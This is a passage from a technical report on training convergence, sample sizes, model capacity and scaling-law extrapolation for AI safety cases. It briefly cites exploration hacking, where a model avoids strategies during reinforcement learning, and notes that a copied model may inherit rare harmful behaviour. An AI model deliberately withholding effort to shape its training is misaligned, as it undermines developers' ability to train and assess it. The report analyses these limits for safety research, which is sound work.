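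With standard settings, too many passes over the data or too many parameters eventually made the held-out loss rise, and the lowest loss was 3.75 nats per token. With the weight decay raised to as much as 30 times its usual value, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The researchers also trained several models with different random seeds and averaged their *logits*, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

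| Method, on the same 200 million tokens | Held-out loss (nats per token) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | Measured |
| Tuned weight decay, 300 million parameters | 3.57 | Measured |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | Fitted curve |
| Average of eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 | Measured |
| One 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text from those eight | 3.36 | Measured |
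| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | Fitted curves |

The measured rows give a lower bound on the excess loss. The average of eight models scores 0.25 nats below a single model's 3.57, so the single model is at least that far above the lowest loss any predictor could reach. The student model in the fifth row has the same size and architecture as the single model but reaches 3.36, so at least 0.21 nats of the excess came from limited data or imperfect optimization, not from limited capacity.

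Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the last row, and 3.75 times as much to match their best actual ensemble, which has five models of 1.4 billion parameters each.

In this setting, training until the training loss reaches its minimum makes the model worse. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained on 10 to 100 million tokens and found that held-out loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes, then rose while the training loss kept falling. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that this penalty grows faster than linearly with the number of repeats, and more steeply for larger models and smaller datasets. A sensible developer would stop before reaching the exact minimum of the training loss, so a theorem about that minimum would not describe the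 model they end up with.

Averaging models exposes only some of the error. In a simplified model with squared loss, Yang and colleagues split the expected error of an ensemble of E members into

shared error + (single-model error − shared error) / E.

The second term comes from the randomness of each model and vanishes as E grows. The first term includes errors from the shared dataset, which adding more models cannot remove. So there may be too few training samples even if averaging barely lowers the loss.

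Later work has extracted more from similar datasets. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, added a second training loss computed on text with some tokens hidden. They estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times the data, for datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had another language model rephrase each document up to 32 times. This lowered the loss of a 300-million-parameter model from 3.55 to 3.41, and joining the generated texts into long documents lowered it further. However, the rephrasing model was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so part of the gain may come from knowledge outside the dataset.

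None of these methods comes close to the loss that unlimited data would give. The 2025 study's curves level off between 1.89 and 1.96 nats as data grow, about 1.2 nats below its best figure for 200 million tokens. At the fitted rate, each halving of this gap takes about 19 times as much text, and reducing it to 0.01 nats per token would take over 100 quadrillion tokens. Such limits are very uncertain. Xu and colleagues got 2.11 or 0.31 from the same 20 runs, depending on the formula. But even large errors in the limits would leave the gap far above the millionths of a nat that a claim about rare acts can require.

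### Bounds computed from the training data

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the training loss, because the optimizer chose the weights to make that loss low. A *compression bound* corrects for this by adding a penalty that grows with the number of models the optimizer could have picked.

Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a code that can describe any model as a string of bits. Each model h gets a share P(h) of the allowed chance of error, with larger shares for shorter descriptions, so that the shares add up to at most 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every model with its own share gives, for all of them at once,

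expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ √([ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/γ)] / (2m)).

The bound holds simultaneously for every model the code can describe, so it still holds for one chosen after looking at the data. For a model whose description takes C bits, Lotfi and colleagues use ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C. If the developer had fixed a single model in advance, P(h) would be 1 and the bound would reduce to the one for held-out data.

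Suppose the training set has eight million documents and the loss is an error rate:

| Description of the model | Amount added to the error rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance (held-out test of the same size) | 0.0004 |
| 2,300 bits | 0.010 |
| 1 million bits | 0.21 |
| 16 billion bits (a billion weights at 16 bits each) | 26 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the last bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it does not guarantee better performance than random guessing. To get a useful bound, the developer has to find a model that fits the data and has a very short description. Lotfi and colleagues start from random weights that a short program can regenerate, let training change them only along a small number of directions, and store those changes at low precision.

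Cross-entropy needs one more step because it has no upper limit. Lotfi and colleagues mix the model's prediction with a small share of uniform guessing, so that no token has a probability near zero. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a 10% share, Δ is 18.8 bits. A one-million-bit model then has a bound 3.9 bits per token above its training loss. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so this bound could easily be non-vacuous. But 3.9 bits is 2.7 nats, over four times the difference between the best and worst rows in the 200-million-token table.

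Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous generalization bounds for language models, including models with over 800 million parameters, and larger models had better bounds. This is good evidence that such models learn regularities and do not just memorize. In 2024, a follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, extended the bounds to models with 70 billion parameters by counting tokens instead of documents. According to that paper, the models with document-level bounds write poor text because they are so severely compressed. But since each token depends on the ones before it, a proof that counts tokens has to take the preceding text as given, so it limits the loss on new continuations of the training texts and not on new documents.

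*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea to a network that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q. The divergence KL(Q‖P) replaces ln(1/P(h)), apart from a small correction, so a network that tolerates noisy weights gets a better bound. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), many of the non-vacuous results hold only for such randomized networks, and the bounds for large language models need compressed or rounded weights. One of the stronger results it lists, for the image classifier MobileViT, still allows errors on 40.9% of ImageNet photographs. In each case the guarantee applies to the altered model, which may not be the one people use.

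For a safety case, a held-out test is usually better than a compression bound. In the eight-million-document example, the test's margin is about 480 times smaller than the bound's margin for the million-bit model, and the test applies to the deployed model as it is. The compression bound is useful mainly when a developer cannot set aside clean data.

Other theorems state in advance how many samples are enough. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers targets that depend on a d-dimensional input only through a few hidden directions. It proves that a two-layer network can learn such a target from a number of samples nearly proportional to d, which is about as few as any method could need. The inputs must be Gaussian, the target must be a polynomial that meets a further condition, and the layers must be trained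 separately. Training of the first layer must also stop at the right time, because sampling noise remains if it stops too early and every neuron points in the strongest direction if it stops too late. The error is guaranteed to vanish only as d grows, so this is another limit theorem and doesn't give a sample count for a particular network.

### Rare kinds of input

A dataset can be more than large enough for the average loss but much too small for one kind of input. Suppose a new bus route, C, accounts for one trip in a million, and the model now has a separate probability of lateness for each route. The training set has ten million trips, with about five million each on A and B, and ten on C.

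Estimating one probability from n trips gives an average excess loss of about 1/(2n) nats. That is 0.0000001 nats on routes A and B and 0.05 nats on route C. Averaged over all trips, the excess is about 0.00000015 nats, which meets even the strict target of a millionth of a nat. But if buses on route C are late half the time, the model's estimate for that route is typically off by 16 percentage points.

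A random held-out test would probably miss this. A sample of a million trips has a 37% chance of containing none on route C. To show that a failure happens on fewer than 1% of route C trips, the developer needs about 300 trips on that route without the failure, and getting that many by random sampling would take about 300 million trips. Collecting the 300 directly is easy, but only if the developer knows that route C exists. Route C's share of trips can also rise after release, which no test on the original mix of trips will reveal.

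### Prompts and attempts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, "the number of samples" can mean the number of prompts or the number of attempts at each prompt. A model that makes 100 attempts at each of 1,000 prompts produces 100,000 responses but sees only 1,000 different prompts.

The difference shows up first in testing. Let B be the variance of the success rate from prompt to prompt, and W the average variance between attempts at the same prompt. With M prompts and k attempts at each, the variance of the measured success rate is

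B/M + W/(Mk).

More attempts per prompt reduce only the second term. If B is 0.15 and W is 0.10, then 1,000 prompts with 100 attempts each give a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. One attempt on each of 100,000 different prompts would take the same number of responses and reduce the standard error to 0.16 percentage points.

The 3/n rule is just as sensitive to dependence between samples. Three million responses without a failure support a limit of one failure in a million only if the responses are independent. If they come from 30,000 prompts with 100 attempts each, and some prompts trigger the failure every time, the developer can only be confident that such prompts make up less than one in 10,000 of all prompts. The overall failure rate could then be 100 times the one-in-a-million limit.

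During training, more attempts per prompt give the model more chances to discover a good response. If it succeeds on a prompt once in 1,000 tries, 16 attempts have a 1.6% chance of including a success, and without a success, the run has no example to reinforce on that prompt. More prompts help with discovery only if a success on one carries over to others. If the model is avoiding certain strategies, as in exploration hacking, adding attempts or prompts may not help.

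Training on many different prompts keeps the model from learning tricks that work only on the prompts it has practised. The developer can check for such tricks by sampling new attempts at the training prompts and comparing the success rate with that on new prompts from the same source. If the rate is 80% on the training prompts and 60% on the new ones, the model has probably trained on too few prompts, and more attempts at the old ones could widen the gap.

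## Whether the model is large enough

More data will not help if no setting of the model's weights produces the behaviour that the theorem guarantees. The loss that remains is the capacity gap. If the theorem describes an ideal predictor or policy, the developer has to show that some setting of the model's weights comes close to that ideal. If it describes an infinitely wide network, as many theorems about training do, the developer has to show that a network of the model's actual width behaves like the infinitely wide one. Neither result implies the other, because an infinitely wide network can learn the wrong behaviour.

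### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, which pass a text through a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel and combines information from different positions. The model can therefore carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it writes its next token.

Complexity theorists describe this limit with circuits. The class *TC⁰* consists of the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the main results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. If its arithmetic precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. With fixed precision,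 it can solve even fewer. For example, no single fixed-precision transformer can tell whether most of the bits are ones in strings of every length.

A transformer that writes out its reasoning reads each token back in before it writes the next, so every token adds another pass through the layers. With logarithmic precision, the limits are:

| Reasoning tokens for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
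|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Only problems that a computer can solve in about n² steps |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume an idealized form of attention, the operation that combines information from different positions. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) cites a proof that two layers can reproduce any polynomial-size circuit, given enough reasoning tokens. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that some polynomial-time problems lie outside TC⁰.

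A developer can use these results to rule out a design. For example, *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) points out that, under a standard assumption about circuits, a transformer without written reasoning cannot evaluate expressions with no limit on nesting depth. If the ideal behaviour includes this task, the developer needs a different design. But the results cannot show that a particular model is large enough, because they concern inputs of unlimited length, and a real model has a fixed size and a maximum input length.

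Suitable weights may also exist without being learnable. The same paper cites a 2026 theorem by Kraus and colleagues about transformers that learn from short examples. Under the theorem's assumptions, these transformers can succeed on inputs of every length only if the problem is in TC⁰, even when they write out their reasoning.

### Weights written by hand

The most direct way to prove that suitable weights exist is to produce them. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier language models received the description and source code of a game, designed a strategy, and set the weights of a small network to play it. One of these networks used only 815 of its 20,486 weights and 6 of the 32 units in its first layer.

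A hand-set network gives an upper bound on the capacity gap. The best network with that architecture has a loss no higher than the hand-set one, so the gap is at most L(hand-set) − L(ideal). If a trained network with the same architecture does worse than the hand-set one, the difference must come from the data or the optimizer.

*Spec2Weights* (2026) makes this comparison. One method has a language model write a program that builds the weights from a plain-language specification, and the other is carefully tuned gradient descent on the same architecture. The paper describes five kinds of failure by gradient descent and proves theorems about two of them. It also cites a 2026 study by Lehmann, in which language models turned game rules into compact networks and training the same architectures from scratch did far worse. In these cases the networks were large enough, but training did not find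 the solution.

The method works only where someone can state a rule for the right behaviour, and nobody can write down the weights of a network that does honest AI research.

### How many facts fit

Unrelated facts follow no rule, so a model has to store them, and a developer can estimate the space they need by counting bits.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store by training small transformers on random strings. They drew each token uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so each carried 11 bits and no pattern could help predict it. A string of 64 tokens carries 704 bits, so if a trained model's loss on that string is 100 bits, the model has memorized the other 604. As the dataset grew, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16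 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are lower limits on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store more. The number of possible weight settings gives an upper limit. A model with P weights of 16 bits each has only 2^(16P) possible settings, so it cannot hold more than 16 bits per parameter.

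Facts seem to take more room than random strings. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest transformer that could perfectly memorize a set of random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". For their larger sets, this smallest transformer stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. They cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

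Suppose a developer wants a model to store 500 million unrelated facts, each naming one of 10 million equally likely entities. Each fact contains log₂ 10,000,000, or 23.25 bits, so the collection contains 11.6 billion bits.

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, each seen 100 times | 1 | 11.6 billion |
| Facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 | 5.8 billion |
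| Random strings | 3.6 | 3.2 billion |
| Upper limit for 16-bit weights | 16 | 0.73 billion |

A model with 8 billion parameters could probably hold the collection after 1,000 repetitions, with some room left for everything else it has to learn, but probably not after 100.

A model with fewer than 0.73 billion parameters is certain to fail. The weights of a model with 500 million parameters hold at most 8 billion bits. Every fact could be recovered from those weights plus a list of corrections, and with an efficient code the length of that list is the model's total loss on the facts. For a typical random collection, the weights and corrections must total at least 11.6 billion bits, so the corrections take at least 3.6 billion bits, or 7.25 bits per fact. A predictor that knew every fact would have zero loss, so the capacity gap is at least that large, however the developer trains the model.

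Real facts are partly predictable from one another, so a model needs less space to store them. In Basareh and colleagues' experiments, smaller models were enough when half the facts mirrored the other half, as "A is a sibling of B" mirrors "B is a sibling of A".

The number of parameters can be misleading unless you also consider their precision. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that roughly √N parameters can memorize N facts. By that count, about 1,000 parameters could store a million yes-or-no answers, but each parameter would need to hold about 1,000 bits. Their own main result, that the number of facts a model can memorize grows exponentially with its width, needs a similar qualification. Their models have a separate list of weights for every entity, and at the largest size these lists make up 99% of all parameters.

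### Comparing the model with an infinitely wide one

The *width* of a network is the number of units in each layer. Theorists often let it grow to infinity, because random differences between units then average out and training becomes easier to analyse. The limit depends on how the starting weights and learning rates change with width. Under one scaling, the network's internal features stay fixed during training in the limit, so the network becomes a *kernel method*, which only learns how to combine them. Under another, called *μP* (maximal update parameterization), the features change during training at every width.

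A developer first has to check that the theorem and the training run use the same scaling. For example, *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) extends earlier proofs of convergence to a global minimum but starts from the kernel scaling, so its conclusions may not carry over to a run that uses μP.

The developer can then run a *width sweep*, training the same recipe with μP and the same data at several widths, such as 512, 1,024 and 2,048. They compare the losses, the predictions on individual test inputs and the internal features across widths. A preliminary test, the *coordinate check*, measures the average size of the features at each width. In *Extending μP* (2026), the average size grew with width under the standard scaling and levelled off under μP, though sometimes only once the model was wide enough.

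In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues trained image classifiers and language models at a range of widths under μP and used the widest network to approximate the infinite one. On five million small synthetic images, a width of 128 was enough for the loss curves to agree throughout training. ImageNet needed a width of about 512, and one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, needed about 4,000. Predictions on individual test inputs also became more alike as the networks got wider.

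On the harder tasks, narrow networks fell behind as training went on, so a network can match its limit early in a run but not at the end. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removed the differences due to the random seed, but the average still did worse than a single wide network. Reusing the training data increased the differences between widths.

Using the widest network in place of the limit also leaves out that network's own distance from the limit. According to *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026), the error of a μP network of width n is of order 1/√n. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) reports the same rate for the training loss of small transformers with widths from 8 to 256. If a model's loss approaches its limit at exactly this rate, doubling the width removes only 29% of the distance. If the losses at the two widths differed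 by 0.01 nats, the narrower network would be 0.034 nats from the limit and the wider one 0.024 nats.

Developers who use μP often tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. Even if this works, the narrow model may not be close to its limit. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) show why in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*. They divided the fall in loss into a part from a few dominant directions in each weight matrix and a remainder. The dominant part was almost the same at every width, and it seems to determine the best learning rate. The remainder kept improving with width, especially late in training, and came largely from harder examples. This is a problem for a safety case, since rare and difficult inputs may be the last to converge.

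Ghosh and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on a synthetic task where the best learning rate changed abruptly at a width of 8,192. A sweep over only smaller widths would have missed this change. Whether a model is wide enough also depends on the optimizer. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that, for some newer optimizers, the infinite-width limit does not describe networks of realistic width well.

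### How fast networks approach their limits

Some recent theorems come with error rates. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, study residual networks, in which each layer adds a small change to a running list of D numbers. With L layers and M hidden units in each, they prove that after a fixed number of training steps the network differs from its infinite limit by at most a constant times

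1/L + √(D/(LM)) + 1/√D.

With the best choice of shape, the error shrinks as P^(−1/6), where P is the number of parameters. At that rate, halving the error takes 64 times as many parameters, and reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many. In experiments, the internal features converged at about this rate. The outputs converged a little faster, at a rate that Chaintron and colleagues conjecture to be P^(−1/5).

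The constant is a bigger problem for a safety case. In the proof, it grows faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and training examples. The experiments measured the error after 15 steps on ten examples. A language model trains for many thousands of steps, which makes the bound far too large to use.

Another theorem covers every input within a fixed range, including rare inputs and ones not in the training data. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (Gibson and Reisinger, 2026) proves that transformers trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer, approach a limit as the number of layers L and the number of attention heads H grow. The error is of order 1/L + L^(−1/3)H^(−1/2). But the transformers it covers have only attention layers, and every position can use information from later positions, which a model that writes text from left to right cannot do.

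The same ratio of depth to width may be harmless in one architecture but not in another. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proves that very deep residual networks behave as if they were infinitely wide, whatever their actual width, provided that each layer's contribution shrinks suitably as layers are added. In ordinary fully connected networks, however, the effects of finite width stop being negligible once depth grows in proportion to width, according to *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026).

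Even a perfect match with the infinite network would not show that the model is near the ideal. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) notes that infinitely wide transformers can approximate any function, but argues that training favours functions that take little computation. If the ideal behaviour requires long computation, the real network could closely match the infinite one while both are far from the ideal.

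### Larger models that are only easier to train

When a larger model does better than a smaller one, the smaller model may lack the capacity to do as well, or it may be able to do as well with weights that training did not find.

Basareh and colleagues produced this confusion deliberately. When they first tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had done, eight times as many facts appeared to need a model nearly five times as wide. When they also tuned the weight decay and the learning rate schedule, the same increase at the top of their range needed a model only about 1.4 times as wide. Training also slowed sharply as models approached the smallest workable size, so a developer with a fixed number of steps would see small models fail and might wrongly blame their size.

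In another example, from *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), a transformer trained in the standard way on multi-digit multiplication settled at a local optimum where it did not connect distant digits. Adding a second training loss for predicting the running sum enabled the model to learn the task.

A developer can separate the two explanations with an *imitation test*:

1. Train the small model and the large model in the usual way and measure their held-out losses.
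2. Train a new copy of the small model to reproduce the large model's probabilities. The large model can label as many new inputs as the developer can afford, so this step need not run short of data.
3. Measure the new copy's loss on the original held-out data.

Suppose the small model has a loss of 3.10 nats per token, the large one 2.95, and the imitator 2.98. A model of the small size can therefore reach a loss of 2.98, so at least 0.12 nats of the small model's excess loss came from its data or its optimizer. The other 0.03 nats could come from those or from the model's size. Kim and colleagues got a result of this kind with a student model trained partly on text from eight other models.

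If the imitator does badly, the test is inconclusive, because imitation is itself a training run and can go wrong. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes the well-known difficulty that a larger teacher does not always produce a better student. *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) explains this as a trade-off in which a larger teacher makes fewer errors but is harder for a small student to copy. Style can also matter. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) notes that a mismatch can arise when the teacher writes long chains of reasoning and the student is used to short ones. A developer should therefore try several teachers, including some of intermediate size, before concluding that the small model is too small.

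A successful imitator shows only that the small model can do about as well as the large one on average. If the large model avoids some strategy or has a rare harmful behavior, the imitator may copy that.

### Debate players of realistic size

The debate safety case requires that some pair of realistically sized models can play the equilibrium, and none of these measurements can show this. Playing the equilibrium takes more than recalling facts, so a storage estimate is not enough. A width sweep only compares the players with wider models, which may have the same faults. An imitation test would need a teacher that already plays the equilibrium, and nobody has one. This is presumably why Buhl and colleagues ask for a proof.

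The existing theorem about prover-estimator debate gives part of the answer, and UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, explains what is missing. The estimator's size depends on the depth of the debate, the number of subclaims at each step, the stability of the answer and the permitted error, but it is not known whether all of these factors are necessary. The proof that a suitable estimator exists also relies on an exponential-time algorithm. UK AISI suspects that this is unavoidable in general and is looking for natural assumptions that would allow a polynomial-time version.

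Even a polynomial factor can be too large in practice. Suppose, for illustration, that the estimator needed (depth × subclaims per step ÷ permitted error)² times as much computation as the prover. With a depth of 10, ten subclaims per step and a permitted error of 0.01, the estimator would need 100 million times as much. To apply the proof to two particular models, the developer would need to know the actual exponents and constants, and have enough computing power to supply the amount they imply.

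## Extrapolating a performance curve to its limit

A developer who cannot calculate the limit of a training process can try to estimate it from a series of runs. They train models with increasing amounts of compute, fit a curve to the losses, and extrapolate to the value where the curve levels off, called the *fitted asymptote*. If the estimate is right, the finished model's distance from the limit is its loss minus the fitted asymptote.

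### Reading the limit from three points

For loss, the usual formula is a power law with a constant term:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

C is the training compute, and A and α are positive constants. As C grows, the second term shrinks to zero and the loss approaches E.

Suppose a developer measures losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.20 nats per token at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. Under the formula, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the second term by the same factor. The loss fell by 0.50 and then by 0.30, so the factor is 0.6. The next falls should be 0.18, 0.108 and so on, which add up to 0.18/(1 − 0.6), or 0.45. The limit is therefore 1.75 nats per token, and the largest run is 0.45 nats above it.

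Small measurement errors have a large effect on this estimate. An error of 0.02 nats in the last loss moves the estimate by six or seven times as much. The estimated limit would be 1.86 if that loss had been 2.22, and 1.61 if it had been 2.18.

The choice of formula can matter even more. The curve

L(C) = 3.963 / (1.905 + log₁₀ C)^0.432

also passes through 3.00, 2.50 and 2.20, but it has no constant term and falls towards zero.

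| Curve | Loss at compute 1,000 | Loss at compute 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, last loss 2.20 | 2.02 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Power law, last loss 2.22 | 2.06 | 1.90 | 1.86 |
| Power law, last loss 2.18 | 1.98 | 1.71 | 1.61 |
| Curve with no floor, last loss 2.20 | 1.99 | 1.62 | 0 |

The limits of the curve with no floor and the power law differ by 1.75 nats, but a fourth run with ten times the compute would barely distinguish the two curves. Forecasting the next run is therefore much easier than estimating the limit.

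### Estimates of the irreducible loss

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a scaling law for language models in which the constant E equals the loss of the ideal predictor. The fitted E estimates that loss only if every other source of loss shrinks to zero as the runs grow. If all the runs share a fault, such as a poor optimizer, the extra loss it causes can end up in the fitted E.

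The best-known estimate comes from the 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues that introduced the language model Chinchilla. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term corresponds roughly to the capacity gap, and the third to the cost of limited data and training steps. Their value for E was 1.69 nats per token.

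Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. Their refit put E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03 and a 95% interval of about 1.76 to 1.88, which excludes the original value. The original estimate was wrong because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the optimizer stop before it had converged.

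The same fault made the published intervals far too narrow. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. Researchers usually get intervals like this by *bootstrapping*, or refitting the curve to many random resamples of the data. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) bootstrapped 115 newly extracted points and got an interval about 0.045 wide. The very narrow interval reappeared when each refit started from the finished fit instead of from scratch.

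For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the correction lowers the estimated excess loss from 0.23 to 0.16 nats per token. Even the corrected value of E is too imprecise for most claims about behaviour. Its standard error is 0.03 nats per token, and an excess loss of 0.01 is enough to make Pinsker's inequality nearly useless for a 100-token response.

Later estimates cover other data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) fits the Chinchilla formula to 64 models trained on human chess games and gets a floor of 0.412 ± 0.009 per token. For general text, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. Kimi-K2-Base had the lowest loss of those models in the same setting, at 0.638.

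Sampling error aside, the true floor cannot be higher than a loss that some model has already reached, so 0.638 is an upper limit. The lower figure depends on the extrapolation. If that figure is correct, Kimi-K2-Base has an excess loss of about 0.03 nats per byte, or 15 nats over a 500-byte passage. The paper repeats its calculations with both values, which is sensible because the lower one is so uncertain.

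*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports a substantial floor for source code under the Chinchilla formula, but one close to zero under a rival formula called Farseer. The paper leans towards the lower value for models that read long contexts, because most long stretches of code occur only once in the data and so have only one recorded continuation. That is a weak reason to expect a floor near zero on new code, since another programmer might have continued the same file differently. Xu and colleagues fitted limits for small text datasets that also depended on the formula.

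### Curves that fit equally well

Forecasts from the same formula can differ, because very different constants can fit the same measurements. The usual procedure starts a local search from many sets of constants and keeps the best result. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other sets of constants that fit at least as well as that result. They fitted the five-constant Chinchilla formula to four published series of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data. At 300 times the largest training compute, the equally good curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

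Some of this disagreement comes from a poor search for the best fit, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. A better search does not remove the problem, because on synthetic data, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still disagreed by a factor of about 75.

Mlodozeniec and Frei's remedy is a certificate for the curve fit:

1. They rewrite the formula so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted losses.
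2. For any box of possible constants, the predictions at its lowest and highest corners then enclose every prediction from inside the box.
3. If even the closest predictions in that range are too far from the measured losses, the program discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and checks each half.
4. The remaining boxes contain every curve that fits nearly as well as the best one, and the program finds the highest and lowest forecasts among them.

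The method took less than a minute to compute each end of the forecast range with three constants, but five constants required too much computation at the precision needed. The factors of 14 to 146 therefore come from an ordinary local search, and the true ranges are at least that wide. The method also treats each measured loss as exact, although a repeat run with a new seed would give a slightly different one. It considers only one formula, so a developer who used it on the three-point example would not find the curve with no floor.

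### Sigmoid curves for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers often track the *pass rate*, the share of attempts that succeed. It cannot exceed 1, and it often rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled this with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

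R₀ is the pass rate before training and A is the fitted asymptote. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The study used over 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). In most experiments, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because the pass rate rises steeply at first and only later follows the curve.

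Their largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the sigmoid to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave an asymptote of 0.645, and the extended curve closely matched the rest of the run. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also remained accurate up to 45,000.

A power law did much worse than the sigmoid on the 100,000 GPU-hour run. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the power law between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, its asymptote was 1.0, a perfect score. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the asymptote fell to 0.74. The sigmoid's asymptote was 0.645 both times. The two formulas become almost identical at high compute, so their estimates differ mainly because the power law fits the earlier part of the run badly.

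To estimate the error on the asymptote, the researchers trained three copies of one recipe. The fitted asymptotes varied by at most 0.015, and the researchers adopted a margin of ±0.02. That margin covers chance differences between runs but not the possibility that the formula is wrong. The fitting program also considered only asymptotes between 0.45 and 0.80. Even if the margin is right, it is two percentage points, which is 200 times as large as an error rate of one in ten thousand.

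These forecasts also started late in each run. According to the fitted constants, the largest run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The larger model had made about 90% of its gain when its forecast began. The forecasts therefore tested whether the curve could predict the last few percent of the gain, which is easier than finding the ceiling from an early part of the run.

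### The ceiling of a recipe

A correct asymptote is the performance one training recipe would reach if it ran forever, and a small change to the recipe can move it. During reinforcement learning, one program generates responses and another updates the weights. Rounding differences make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the update depends on the ratio of those probabilities. Khatri and colleagues had both programs compute the model's final layer at higher precision (32 bits), which raised the fitted asymptote of their baseline recipe from 0.52 to 0.61.

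A developer using the original recipe could have trained until the pass rate levelled off near 0.52 and fitted a curve that matched the data very well. The developer could then have concluded that the run had almost reached its limit, even though the same model could have scored nine percentage points higher on the same problems.

The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so 0.52 is an extrapolation from a short run. The fix also mattered less in other settings. Removing it from ScaleRL, the recipe that combined the study's best choices, made little difference to the eight-billion-parameter model but hurt the larger one.

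Several other choices moved the ceiling too:

| Setup | Fitted asymptote |
|---|---|
| Baseline recipe | 0.52 |
| Baseline with the precision fix | 0.61 |
| ScaleRL | 0.610 |
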